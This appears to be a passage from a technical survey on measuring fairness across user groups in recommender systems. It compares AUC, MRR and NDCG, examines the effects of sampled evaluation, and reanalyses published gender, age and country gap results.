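The condition therefore needs a second curve, for recall at k, the share of a user's liked items that are in the top k, averaged over the group. If all users have the same number of liked items, the proof above works for AUC and NDCG with recall in place of the hit rate. A group whose two curves are at least as high as another group's at every k then cannot score lower on any of the three metrics.

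Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023), in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, measure how strongly a metric reacts to a user's best-placed and worst-placed liked items. To test the best-placed one, they put all the others at the bottom of the list and move it from first place down to just above them. To test the worst-placed one, they put all the others at the top and move it from just below them to the very end. With two liked items in a list of 50, these moves cost:

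| Move | AUC | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-placed item falls from rank 1 to 49, other item at rank 50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Worst-placed item falls from rank 2 to 50, other item at rank 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Two user groups would have reason to prefer different metrics if members of one want a single good film and members of the other want to find everything relevant, as researchers looking for papers do.

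Neither curve is enough to tell which group is better served if users have different numbers of liked items. One group can be better served both among users with one liked item and among users with five, yet have a lower average NDCG because more of its members have five. Diaz and colleagues point out that metrics become less sensitive to a badly placed last liked item as the number of liked items grows, so people with few liked items can dominate an average. It is safer to compare users who have the same number of liked items and then combine the results with the same weights for both groups.

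### Ranking against a sample of items

All of this assumes that we know the liked item's true rank. Scoring a whole catalogue for every user can take a lot of computing, so many researchers instead rank the liked item against a small random sample of other items. Krichene and Rendle show in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* that this sampling changes what most metrics measure.

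If the liked item is at rank r in a catalogue of n items, a randomly drawn other item ranks above it with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1). The sampled rank is 1 plus the number of drawn items that do so. When only one other item is drawn, the liked item comes first with probability (n − r)/(n − 1), which is its AUC, and second otherwise. The expected value of any metric f is then

f(2) + AUC × [f(1) − f(2)]

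When each relevant item is ranked against one randomly sampled irrelevant item, the expected value of any metric that scores first place above second increases linearly with AUC. All such metrics, including MRR and NDCG, therefore rank user groups in the same order as AUC. Sampling more irrelevant items gradually restores the emphasis on the top of the list.

The effect is easy to see with the invented groups. Suppose that their 50 items are the entire catalogue and that a researcher ranks each liked item against nine others drawn at random. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Back to All-Entity Ranking*, give an exact formula for the expected reciprocal rank of an item at rank r among N items when the sample contains K others. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, it is

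[C(N, K + 1) − C(N − r, K + 1)] / [r × C(N − 1, K)]

The expected NDCG follows from the same probabilities, and AUC does not change.

| Group | AUC, either way | MRR, all 50 items | MRR, 10 items | NDCG, all 50 items | NDCG, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.415 | 0.465 | 0.538 |
| B | 0.959 | 0.333 | 0.827 | 0.500 | 0.872 |
| C | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.583 | 0.601 | 0.678 |

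With ten items, all three metrics order the groups B, C, A, so the conflict disappears from the results even though the recommendations are the same. Group B gains most because only two items rank above each liked item. A sample of nine misses both 66% of the time, and the liked item then appears to rank first. The true MRR order of C, A, B returns only when the sample contains at least 45 of the other 49 items.

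Sampling cannot reverse the order of groups whose full hit-rate curves do not cross, except by chance. An item with a lower true rank always has a lower expected score in the sample, so the sampled metric still rewards higher ranks and the proof still applies. That is why C stays ahead of A in every column.

Real catalogues are far larger than 50 items, so the distortion can be greater. In Rendle's example with 10,000 items, five users with liked items at ranks from 2 to 5,342 score higher than five users with liked items at rank 100 on both MRR and NDCG (0.208 against 0.150 on NDCG). With 99 sampled items, the first group scores lower on both, averaging 0.325 against 0.630 on MRR and 0.460 against 0.724 on NDCG. AUC favours the second group with or without sampling. Someone who saw only the sampled results would find that all three metrics agree and conclude that the second group was clearly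 better served, although none of its users would find a liked item in the first 99 results.

This affects fairness tests directly. Guo and colleagues drew 49 random films from a MovieLens catalogue of 3,883. Krichene and Rendle estimate the true rank from the sampled rank as

1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) / (number of sampled items)

By this formula, each place in the sampled list corresponds to about 79 places in the full catalogue ranking, so sampled rank 3 corresponds to a true rank of about 160. A liked film at true rank 79 would come first in the sample for 37% of users. MRR and NDCG gaps from such a test are therefore poor evidence about which users get good films on the first screen. Sampling does not change AUC gaps on average, as long as every item is equally likely to be drawn.

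### Whether to sample at all

Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling wherever possible. In their MovieLens experiment, the sampled scores varied little from one draw to the next but were biased, and the worst recommender looked like the best on NDCG and similar metrics. Calculating the metric from the estimated true rank reduces the bias but makes the results noisier, which is a particular drawback for user groups because they are often small.

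Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, describe a "blind spot" at the top of the list. With 100 items sampled from 10,000, a liked item that comes first in the sample is probably in the top 100 or so of the full list, but the test cannot show whether it is in the top 50. They propose repeatedly doubling the sample for each user whose liked item comes first, until another item ranks above it or the sample reaches a set limit. They then estimate how ranks are distributed across all users. An audit of user groups would need a separate estimate for each group, because a single estimate for all users does not measure the gap between groups.

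The case for sampling is based on the log being incomplete. In *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023) question whether a full-catalogue score is the right thing to estimate. They simulated users whose tastes they knew completely, hid most of those tastes from the recommenders, and compared the test scores with the true ones. Full-catalogue scores were too low for every recommender, and scores from 1,000 sampled items were closer to the true scores. This is probably because a full list contains many items that the user would enjoy but the log doesn't record, and these push the recorded item down the ranking.

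This is a good argument against treating full-catalogue scores as the truth, but it does not justify using small samples to compare groups. In the same simulation, the size of the error in NDCG differed between recommenders, and it could also differ between groups. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand also found that drawing items at random exaggerates the quality of recommenders that favour popular items. The liked items in a log are mostly popular and the random ones mostly obscure, so a recommender can separate them by popularity alone. This would probably inflate the scores of a group with mainstream tastes but not those of a group with unusual tastes.

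They recommend giving popular items a higher chance of being drawn, although random sampling was more accurate in their simulation. Yu and Ha prove that unequal chances change which ordering of the items scores best, because an item that the sampler draws often needs stronger evidence to justify a high rank. AUC is also no longer guaranteed to match its full-catalogue value on average.

Recent work still uses sampled candidate lists, but more cautiously. *When History Misleads* (2026), which proposes a recommender built on a language model, uses them only to compare methods that rank exactly the same items. Even these comparisons can be unreliable. Yu and Ha tested six models on four datasets of user activity, and on three of the datasets at least one pair of models swapped ranks when they replaced 20 sampled items with the full catalogue. The justification for sampling is weaker for comparisons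 between user groups, because women and men in a test do not share candidate lists.

A sampled test also puts the liked item on every user's list, which a working recommender may fail to do. Many systems first retrieve a few hundred candidates and then rank only those. *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) points out that average NDCG, with one liked item per user, cannot exceed the share of users whose liked item is among the candidates. Across eight datasets, retrieving 100 candidates found 2% to 19% of the liked items. On the three main datasets, which cover Amazon products, NDCG@10 was 92% to 95% lower with retrieved candidates than in a test where the liked item was always among the candidates.

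Suppose retrieval finds the liked item for 20% of men and 10% of women, and the ranking stage puts it first whenever it is retrieved. NDCG is then 0.20 for men and 0.10 for women. If the researcher instead adds the liked item to every list and the ranking stage still puts it first, AUC, MRR and NDCG are all 1 for both groups. None of the three metrics shows a gap, because the test bypasses retrieval, which caused it.

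## Conflicts between the metrics in published experiments

Most experiments on user-side fairness compare groups on one metric, usually NDCG. Guo and colleagues reported AUC, MRR and NDCG gaps for four neural networks that predict clicks (Wide&Deep, DeepFM, DCN and FGCNN). They did this on four datasets, so their results show how often the same model is fairest on all three metrics.

### Four models on four datasets

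On every dataset, each model ranked a user's most recent liked item against 49 random ones and recommended the top five. The user groups came from every combination of the recorded attributes:

| Dataset | Users | Attributes that define the groups | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 6,040 | gender, age, occupation | 294 |
| LFM360K (Last.fm) | about 260,000 | gender, age, nationality | 53,058 |
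| BlackFriday (shop purchases) | 5,889 | gender, age, occupation, type of city, years in the city, marital status | 8,820 |
| Amazon (electronics) | 175,878 | number of purchases, total spending, most expensive purchase | 1,000 |

The Amazon data contain no personal details, so those groups reflect shopping behaviour rather than sensitive attributes. BlackFriday has more possible groups than shoppers.

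The gap for each model is the range of its group scores. An exhaustive search, which calculates the score of every group, produced these gaps on two of the datasets:

| Model | MovieLens AUC | MovieLens MRR | MovieLens NDCG | BlackFriday AUC | BlackFriday MRR | BlackFriday NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 0.254 | 0.482 | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.815 | 0.273 |
| DeepFM | 0.234 | 0.623 | 0.201 | 0.282 | 0.701 | 0.241 |
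| DCN | 0.251 | 0.519 | 0.177 | 0.278 | 0.750 | 0.249 |
| FGCNN | 0.266 | 0.587 | 0.207 | 0.244 | 0.847 | 0.287 |

On MovieLens, DeepFM is the fairest model by AUC but the least fair by MRR, while FGCNN is the least fair by NDCG. On BlackFriday, DeepFM is the least fair by AUC and the fairest by both MRR and NDCG, and the fairness ranking of the models by AUC is the exact reverse of the rankings by the other two metrics.

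These conflicts are over which models have larger gaps between user groups, not over which groups a model serves better. The range depends on the two groups that are furthest apart, which may be different for AUC and MRR. DeepFM could have the smallest AUC gap and the largest MRR gap even if its user groups ranked in the same order on both metrics.

### Whether AUC and MRR gaps move in opposite directions

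Guo and colleagues conclude that the AUC gap and the MRR gap correlate negatively on all four datasets, while the MRR gap and the NDCG gap correlate positively. They infer that switching to a model with a smaller MRR gap may increase the AUC gap. If that held in general, developers would have to choose between the two kinds of fairness.

The published gaps support the positive correlation between MRR and NDCG, at least in the exhaustive search, but not the negative one between AUC and MRR. The paper contains two sets of gaps for this purpose. One comes from the exhaustive search and the other from FAIRREC's own algorithm, which is faster because it examines only some of the groups. Calculating the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between AUC gaps and MRR gaps over the four models gives:

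| Dataset | Exhaustive search | FAIRREC's faster search |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | −0.34 | 0.05 |
| LFM360K | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| BlackFriday | −0.97 | 0.36 |
| Amazon | −0.08 | −0.90 |

Neither column is negative throughout, and on every dataset except Amazon the sign depends on which search was used. On BlackFriday, for example, the faster search missed the pair of groups with the largest AUC gap for DeepFM and gave a gap of 0.235 instead of 0.282. This one miss makes DeepFM appear to be the fairest of the four models by AUC, when it is the least fair.

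Each correlation is also computed from only four models, so it must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the −0.97 on BlackFriday does. The models barely differ on some datasets, too. On LFM360K, all four AUC gaps lie between 0.063 and 0.071, so tiny changes can reorder them.

The experiment therefore shows that AUC and MRR can rank models differently, as the hit-rate condition predicts, but not that improving one makes the other worse.

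### NDCG gaps that are too small

In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the NDCG gap is between 0.30 and 0.36 times the MRR gap. Standard NDCG with one liked item per user could not produce this pattern, because it is never lower than the reciprocal rank and never more than 0.19 above it. FGCNN's MRR gap on BlackFriday is 0.847, so the NDCG gap between the same two groups would be at least 0.66. The largest NDCG gap between any two groups would then also be at least 0.66, but the reported value is 0.287.

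The likely cause is the divisor in NDCG, the ideal DCG, which is 1 for a user with one liked item but 2.95 for a user with five. If the software calculated it as though all five recommended items could be liked, every NDCG score would have shrunk to 0.34 of its proper value, which fits the pattern. Multiplying FGCNN's NDCG gap by 2.95 gives about 0.84, almost the same as its MRR gap.

The formula printed in the paper, with predicted scores as relevance grades, cannot be the explanation, because it would leave no gap at all.

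A constant divisor does not change which model or group does better by NDCG, so the conflicts in the table remain. But the sizes of the values are misleading, because a reader who compares 0.287 with 0.847 might think that the groups are far more equal by NDCG than by MRR.

### What the smallest groups contribute

Guo and colleagues left the smallest groups out of every search. The paper gives the threshold as 0.001 percent of users, but the intended figure is probably a fraction of 0.001, or 0.1 percent. On LFM360K, 0.001 percent would be fewer than three people, and averages over groups that small would differ by far more than the MRR gaps of about 0.2 reported there. A threshold of 0.1 percent is about 6 people on MovieLens and BlackFriday, 176 on Amazon and 260 on LFM360K.

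MRR gaps run from 0.48 to 0.85 on the two datasets that allow groups of six, and from 0.12 to 0.22 on the other two, which have larger minimum group sizes. Chance alone could account for much of this. If reciprocal ranks have a standard deviation of 0.35, the average for six people has a standard error of about 0.14. The highest and lowest of a hundred such averages would then typically be about 0.7 apart, even if the recommender served every group equally well.

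A third method in the paper, TestSGD, skips groups below a chosen size. On BlackFriday the effect is drastic:

| Smallest group allowed | DeepFM, AUC gap | DeepFM, MRR gap | FGCNN, AUC gap | FGCNN, MRR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 users | 0.282 | 0.701 | 0.244 | 0.847 |
| about 12 users | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.171 | 0.472 |
| about 30 users | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.103 |

When only groups of at least 30 are counted, each gap shrinks by more than 85%. DeepFM, which had the largest AUC gap and the smallest MRR gap of the four models, now has the second-smallest AUC gap and the second-largest MRR gap. Because this conflict reverses when the smallest groups are excluded, it is weak evidence about the models.

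The MovieLens conflict is more robust. With groups of at least 60 people, DeepFM still has the smallest AUC gap (0.067) and the largest MRR gap (0.205). Wide&Deep's gaps are nearly the same, at 0.068 and 0.198, so the difference between the two models hardly matters.

Guo and colleagues treat the exhaustive search as ground truth and rate the other methods by how close they come to it. That makes sense for testing a search algorithm meant to find the largest gap in the data, but that gap does not necessarily describe how the recommender treats people. Skipping small groups may also leave out a badly served minority.

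Adding attributes can also make the metrics disagree. For Wide&Deep on MovieLens, all three gaps grow as the groups become finer. The AUC gap is 0.002 for gender alone, 0.032 for gender and age, and 0.254 once occupation is included. The corresponding MRR gaps are 0.016, 0.100 and 0.482. On BlackFriday, however, adding occupation to the other five attributes raises the MRR gap from 0.661 to 0.815 but lowers the AUC gap from 0.297 to 0.247. Splitting groups further cannot by itself narrow the gap, so the AUC gap probably fell because some of the new groups were too small to be included.

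Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by re-ranking the lists of the worst-served tenth of groups, separately for MRR and NDCG. On MovieLens this cut DeepFM's MRR gap from 0.577 to 0.396 and its NDCG gap from 0.201 to 0.131. They did not do the same for AUC, so the experiment does not show whether re-ranking aimed at the top of the list would also narrow the AUC gap.

### Women and men on MovieLens and Last.fm

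Comparing women with men avoids the problem of very small groups. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) reported that recommendation quality differed significantly between women and men on Last.fm and MovieLens data, and between age groups on one of the datasets. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) repeated the study with more metrics and attributes.

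They trained a standard matrix factorisation model, which represents each user and item by 50 numbers learned from past behaviour. They dropped LFM360K listeners with 40 or fewer artists, roughly a tenth of the users, and tested five random samples of 5,000 people. On MovieLens they tested everyone, in five rounds. For each test user, they hid a random 20% of the items, generated 1,000 recommendations, and scored the list with NDCG, MRR and rank-biased precision (RBP).

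To compare groups, Neophytou and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test. It puts all the scores in order and checks whether some groups tend to sit higher in that order than chance would explain. The table shows which differences were statistically significant:

| Comparison | NDCG | RBP | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Last.fm | yes | no | no |
| Gender, MovieLens | yes | yes | no |
| Age, Last.fm | yes | yes | yes |
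| Age, MovieLens | yes | yes | no |
| Country by number of users, Last.fm | yes | yes | yes |
| Country by GDP, Last.fm | yes | no | no |

By NDCG, men got better recommendations than women on both datasets, but the difference in MRR was not significant on either. The MRR gap of 0.016 between women and men in Guo and colleagues' Wide&Deep result on MovieLens may also be insignificant, since it is less than two standard errors if reciprocal ranks have a standard deviation of about 0.35.

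For age, the choice of groups mattered as much as the choice of metric. The 2018 study used irregular age brackets, some with very few people. Neophytou and colleagues sorted Last.fm listeners into brackets of roughly equal size and found that recommendation quality declined gradually with age, a trend that the earlier brackets had hidden. They could not regroup MovieLens users because that dataset records only preset age brackets, but the scores there also fell with age.

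The results by country depended on how the researchers sorted the countries. Listeners from countries with many users in the data got better recommendations than those from countries with few. When the researchers sorted the countries by GDP, as a rough indicator of social marginalisation, they found no such trend, although the NDCG differences were significant.

### Why MRR can miss a gap that NDCG finds

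Neophytou and colleagues do not explain why MRR differs from the other metrics. One reason is probably that their users had many hidden items. The average Last.fm listener in the data had 50 artists, about ten of them hidden, and MRR counts only the highest-ranked hidden one. If every user had had exactly one hidden item, NDCG and MRR would have put the users in the same order. The Kruskal-Wallis test uses only that order, so it would have given the same result for both metrics.

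Suppose a man and a woman each have four hidden films. His are at ranks 2, 10, 30 and 100, and hers are at ranks 2, 20, 100 and 500. Both have a reciprocal rank of 0.5, but his NDCG is 0.50 and hers is 0.44. If this pattern is common, men and women find their first hidden film equally soon, but the women's other hidden films rank lower.

The table of significant differences fits this explanation. NDCG differed significantly in all six comparisons, RBP in four and MRR in two. RBP falls between the other two because it counts every hit but gives little weight to those far down the ranking.

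MRR is also noisier than NDCG. A single item moving from rank 2 to rank 1 doubles a user's reciprocal rank, whereas an NDCG score based on ten items changes much less. With the same number of users, a test on MRR is more likely to miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that the gap is zero.

This does not make NDCG a better measure of what users experience, because nobody reads 1,000 recommendations. A listener whose ten hidden artists are at ranks 100, 200, 300 and so on to 1,000 has an NDCG of 0.25 but a reciprocal rank of 0.01. Part of the gender gap in NDCG could come from ranks that no user would see. Calculating NDCG@10 as well would have shown whether it does.

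Usage also complicates the comparison. Neophytou and colleagues trained a second model to predict each user's NDCG from age, gender, country, usage and the popularity of the user's choices. As a control, they included the last digit of the user ID, which should predict nothing, and found no significant differences between users grouped by that digit. Usage was the strongest predictor on both datasets, followed by the popularity of the user's choices. Age came next, ahead of gender. Men and younger people used Last.fm more. The highest of seven usage brackets included 16% of men and 11% of women.

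Heavy users give the recommender more data to learn from, but they also score higher simply because more of their films are hidden for testing. Someone who has rated 20 films has four hidden films in this test, and someone who has rated 500 has a hundred. A random list of 1,000 of the 3,952 films would give them average NDCGs of about 0.05 and 0.15. MRR also rises, from under 0.01 to about 0.10, because the first liked film tends to appear sooner when there are more of them. A gap in NDCG between groups with different numbers of hidden films is therefore partly due to that difference in numbers.

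### Recall and precision beside NDCG

In *How Fair is Your Diffusion Recommender Model?*, Malitesta, Marras and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between women and men for eleven recommenders, plus one that recommends at random and one that recommends whatever is popular. Two of the eleven, DiffRec and its lighter variant L-DiffRec, are diffusion models, which learn to reconstruct a user's history from a noisy copy. The study used MovieLens and Foursquare visits to places in Tokyo, and reported NDCG and recall, the share of liked items found, for the top 20 recommendations.

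The table shows the gaps in percentage points for some of the models:

| Model | MovieLens, recall | MovieLens, NDCG | Tokyo, recall | Tokyo, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| UltraGCN | 0.06 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| LightGCN | 0.19 | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| MultiVAE | 0.48 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| ItemkNN | 1.08 | 1.98 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| DiffRec | 0.86 | 2.03 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
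| L-DiffRec | 0.66 | 2.25 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Recall and NDCG mostly give similar fairness rankings. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between the recall gaps and the NDCG gaps is about 0.7 on each dataset, but a few models rank very differently on the two metrics. On MovieLens, ItemkNN is the least fair by recall but seventh by NDCG, while MultiVAE is the least fair by NDCG and sixth by recall. On the Tokyo data, UltraGCN is the least fair by recall and shares eighth place by NDCG.

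One of these conflicts affects Malitesta and colleagues' conclusion that L-DiffRec is fairer than DiffRec on both datasets. Both metrics support this conclusion on the Tokyo data, but only recall supports it on MovieLens. The MovieLens gap in NDCG between women and men is 2.25 points for L-DiffRec and 2.03 for DiffRec.

The random recommender provides a check on the arithmetic above because it does not use information about anyone's taste. Its recall should be the same for women and men, and on MovieLens the recall gap is only 0.01 points. Its NDCG gap is 0.19 points, about 17% of its average NDCG of 1.14. This gap could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if one gender had more liked films in the test data. The eleven trained models have proportionally similar NDCG gaps on MovieLens, between 10% and 20% of the average score. Much of the NDCG gender gap on this dataset may therefore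 reflect how many films people rated rather than how well the models learned their tastes.

Recall has the opposite bias. A user with 100 liked films in the test data cannot have a recall above 0.20 on a list of 20, even if every recommendation is right. So NDCG tends to be too high for a group with more liked items, and recall too low. Like NDCG, precision (the share of recommended items that the user liked) tends to favour that group, because it does not account for how many liked items there were to find.

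Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, report scores for men and women by NDCG, precision and F1, a combination of precision and recall. Their subject is whether outsiders can make a recommender less fair by creating fake accounts, but they also give the scores before any attack. On a small Last.fm dataset, with lists of 50 songs, the results (times 100) were:

| Model | NDCG, men | NDCG, women | Precision, men | Precision, women |
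|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 24.64 | 24.44 | 10.85 | 9.06 |
| LightGCN | 26.01 | 23.86 | 10.45 | 8.70 |
| NCF with fairness training | 26.08 | 26.13 | 11.10 | 9.38 |

NCF has almost no gender gap in NDCG (0.20), while LightGCN's is more than ten times as large (2.15). Their gaps in precision are nearly the same (1.79 and 1.75). The fairness training, which penalizes differences in training error between men and women, puts women slightly ahead in NDCG but leaves them 1.72 points behind in precision. An operator who checked only NDCG would report that the gap had closed, although men still found 5.6 songs they liked among 50 recommendations and women 4.7.

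The precision gap probably arises because the women had fewer hidden songs to find, in which case NDCG is the fairer comparison. But the dataset has only 319 men and 220 women, so chance could easily produce a two-point NDCG gap.

On MovieLens, Wang and Ge found that NCF and LightGCN both scored higher for men on all three metrics. LightGCN's NDCG was 6.06 for men and 5.87 for women, and its precision was 2.02 for men and 1.81 for women. Researchers have now found the male advantage in NDCG on this dataset with matrix factorisation in 2021 and with neural and graph models in 2026. None of these later experiments measures AUC gaps, so they cannot show whether the supposed opposition between AUC and MRR gaps also recurs.

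### Studies that compare groups on one metric

Many studies calculate several metrics for all users together but only one or two for the groups. Rampisela and colleagues reported the hit rate, MRR, precision and NDCG for their language models, but measured disparity only with NDCG and precision, which gave similar results. Fewer than four in ten MovieLens users had any hit among the ten suggestions, so both metrics probably did little more than separate users with a hit from users without one.

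In *Assessing Unfairness in GNN-Based Recommender Systems*, Chizari, Tajfar and Moreno-García tested eight recommenders, four of them graph neural networks, which learn from the network of links between users and items. They calculated recall, precision, MRR, hit rate and NDCG on film, music and book data, but compared gender and age groups by NDCG alone. On MovieLens, the graph model SGL had both the lowest NDCG and the largest gap between women and men. On Last.fm, older women got the poorest recommendations of the gender and age subgroups. Because the paper doesn't report the other metrics for each group, readers can't tell whether these results would hold under them.

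Because a variance or a largest gap hides how individual groups fare, Chizari and colleagues show each group's score in a chart.

*A Comparative Fairness Study in News Recommendation Systems*, by Salcedo and Bellogín, used a week of reading data from the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen. The data covers 640,502 readers and 20,428 articles, and includes each reader's device, operating system and country. For all readers together, NDCG and MRR ranked the six recommenders almost identically. The autoencoder EASE was the best by both metrics, and the rankings differed only in whether the neural model NeuMF or random selection was the worst.

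To compare reader groups, however, Salcedo and Bellogín used bias disparity, which measures whether a recommender shows a group more of one kind of article than the group's reading history would suggest. A value near zero means that the recommendations match the history. A recommender that suggests the most-read articles to everyone scored between 1.12 and 1.63 for articles with negative sentiment on phones, desktops and tablets, so it recommended more negative news to all three groups than their histories would suggest. Bias disparity does not measure whether phone readers got better-ranked articles than desktop readers. The data would allow that comparison, and it would be a good test of the metrics because a phone screen shows fewer articles at once.

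*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) also relies on one quality metric. It studies how preparing a language model's training data affects women and men, and younger and older users. It measures quality by the hit rate at 10, using prompts that do not mention the user's gender or age. In one comparison, the gender gap rose from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. Balancing the data by age narrowed the age gap and largely preserved the overall hit rate. The hit rate at 10 counts a liked item equally whether it ranks first or tenth, so neither result shows how often each group finds a liked item in first place, which accounts for most of an MRR gap.

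## Does a measured gap show unfair treatment?

Suppose an audit of a film recommender finds that women's average NDCG is 0.05 lower than men's. To conclude that the recommender treats women unfairly, a critic needs five premises:

1. A user's score tracks how much the user gains from the recommendations.
2. The same score means the same quality of service in both groups.
3. The gap is too large to be due to chance.
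4. The recommender causes the gap.
5. The operator owes both groups equal scores.

If one of them fails, the gap may still be worth investigating, but the conclusion does not follow.

### The score tracks what users gain

AUC, MRR and NDCG measure how closely a ranking agrees with the choices in a log, not whether the recommendations helped the users. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a survey of research on search engines and recommenders, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021) mention a well-known disconnect between offline scores and live measures of satisfaction. A comparison between groups can still be valid if the scores are off by the same amount for everyone. This requires measurement invariance, which means that equally satisfied people get the same score whichever group they belong to.

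Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, studied this problem on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where auditors also have to infer satisfaction from behaviour. Their data cover two weeks in February 2016 and 32 million views of a results page by 4 million American users who had stated their age and gender at registration. The four measures were a model's estimate of how well the search went, the number of clicks, the number of clicks that kept the user on a page for more than 30 seconds, and how often users rephrased their query, which usually means that the first attempt failed. Older users did better than younger ones on all four measures, while women and men did equally well.

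The age gap could have come from differences in what people searched for. Navigational queries, which look for one particular site, are easy to answer, and they made up 30% of older users' queries but only 13% of younger users'. The gap could also have come from differences in how people read. If older people read more slowly, some of them will stay on a useless page for 30 seconds, which the measure counts as a success.

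Mehrotra and colleagues therefore compared the age groups in three other ways:

- They kept only navigational queries that each age group had issued at least ten times, and only the views in which users saw the same first eight results and ended on the same one. The age differences mostly disappeared, but just 1.2 million of the 32 million views were left.
- They fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the topic and difficulty of the query, which let them use all kinds of queries. Older users came out slightly ahead, and by more on the hard queries.
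- They paired views of the same query by users from different groups, and counted one user as more satisfied only if the measures differed by a wide margin. For every pairing of age groups, the estimated probability that one side was more satisfied lay between 0.44 and 0.56, where 0.5 means no difference.

Mehrotra and colleagues then applied the pairing method to a competing search engine and again found older users slightly ahead. Because two companies had built the engines independently, the researchers suspect that the remaining gap reflects age differences in behavior rather than in satisfaction.

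A score can also mislead in the other direction, because badly served people may stop bringing their hard tasks. Suppose two groups each have six easy and four hard things to look up every week. The engine succeeds on 90% of easy tasks for both groups, but on hard tasks it succeeds 60% of the time for one group and 20% for the other. The first group keeps using it for everything and has an average success rate of 0.78. The second group takes its hard tasks elsewhere, so its average is 0.90, which is higher even though the engine serves that group worse.

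The Bing audit contains no evidence that this happened, though it could explain older users' large share of navigational queries as well as a plain preference for familiar sites could. Matching doesn't help, since it keeps only the easy queries. Recommender tests have the same weakness because the hidden liked items come from what people did on the service. A listener who has given up on finding Portuguese folk music there and now plays only chart hits will have chart hits as hidden items. Those are easy to predict, so the listener's NDCG will be high.

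Asking a sample of users from each group how satisfied they are would test this premise more directly, but it costs money and still misses people who have stopped using the system.

### Scores are comparable across groups

A recommender that orders items at random treats all users alike, so it can be used to check the metrics. If two groups get different scores under a random ranking, the difference comes from the metric and the test data.

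Take a list of n items of which a user likes m. In a random order, each place holds a liked item with probability m/n. Write D(j) for the sum of the first j discounts, 1/log2(i + 1), so that D(1) is 1 and D(10) is 4.544. The expected DCG@10 is (m/n) × D(10), and the ideal DCG@10 is D(m) for up to ten liked items and D(10) for more. Therefore

expected NDCG@10 = (m/n) × D(10) / D(min(m, 10))

If 1,000 items are ranked at random, the expected NDCG@10 for a user with one liked item is 0.001 × 4.544 = 0.0045, where 4.544 is D(10), the sum of the discounts over the top ten positions. For a user with ten liked items, the expected value is 0.0100, because D(10) is also the ideal DCG and cancels.

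The expected reciprocal rank depends on where the first of the m liked items lands. With H(x) for the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x, and H(0) = 0, it is

expected reciprocal rank = m / (n − m + 1) × [H(n) − H(m − 1)]

If 1,000 items are ranked at random, the expected reciprocal rank of the first liked item is 7.485/1,000 = 0.0075 for a user with one liked item and 10/991 × (7.485 − 2.829) = 0.047 for a user with ten. The expected AUC is 0.5 for both users, because each liked item is equally likely to rank above or below any other item.

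| Liked items among 1,000 | NDCG@10 | MRR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0075 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.047 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1000 | 0.256 | 0.5 |

Groups with longer histories usually have more liked items in the test data, which raises their NDCG and MRR even when the service they get is no better.

These differences are tiny for users with ten liked items or fewer, but they grow once the recommender is reasonably accurate. Suppose it works equally well for every user, picking out a set of 50 of the 1,000 items that includes everything the user likes and ordering those 50 at random. A user with one liked item then has an expected NDCG@10 of 0.091 and an expected reciprocal rank of 0.090. A user with ten has 0.200 and 0.407. AUC is nearly the same for both, at 0.975 and 0.980.

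A better objection is that people who like more things are better off, because they are more likely to see something they enjoy in any list, even a random one. MRR correctly reflects this, so whether the premise holds depends on what the gap is supposed to show. The higher MRR is reasonable as a measure of how much each group benefits, but misleading as a measure of how well the recommender does its job for each group, since the recommender in the example does its job equally well for both.

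Subtracting each user's random score does not fix the comparison. In the example with 50 items, it changes the NDCG scores from 0.091 and 0.200 to 0.086 and 0.190, so most of the gap remains. Hiding the same number of liked items for every user works better. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz did this when they compared women and men, hiding five ratings for each of 1,500 test users. However, this method excludes people with too few recorded choices, and they may well be the users the recommender serves worst.

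### The gap is not chance

A group score is an average over the users in the test, and a different sample of users from the same group would have produced a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates how much the average typically varies between such samples. It is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of users.

Individual scores vary a lot, so the average for a small group is imprecise. In a test like the MovieLens runs by Rampisela and colleagues, where most users score zero and the rest score fairly high, a standard deviation of 0.33 is realistic. Their smallest group had 2 users and their largest 279, so the standard errors would be 0.33/√2 = 0.23 and 0.33/√279 = 0.02. An average NDCG of 0.10 in the group of two is compatible with a true value anywhere from zero to above 0.5.

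Noise inflates the range in particular, because the range picks out the luckiest and the unluckiest group. The table shows what happens if 620 users, the size of that MovieLens test, all get equally good recommendations and the researcher splits them into equal groups:

| Number of groups | Users per group | Standard error | Typical range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 310 | 0.019 | 0.02 |
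| 12 | about 52 | 0.046 | 0.15 |
| 36 | about 17 | 0.080 | 0.34 |

Real groups differ in size, which usually makes the range larger still.

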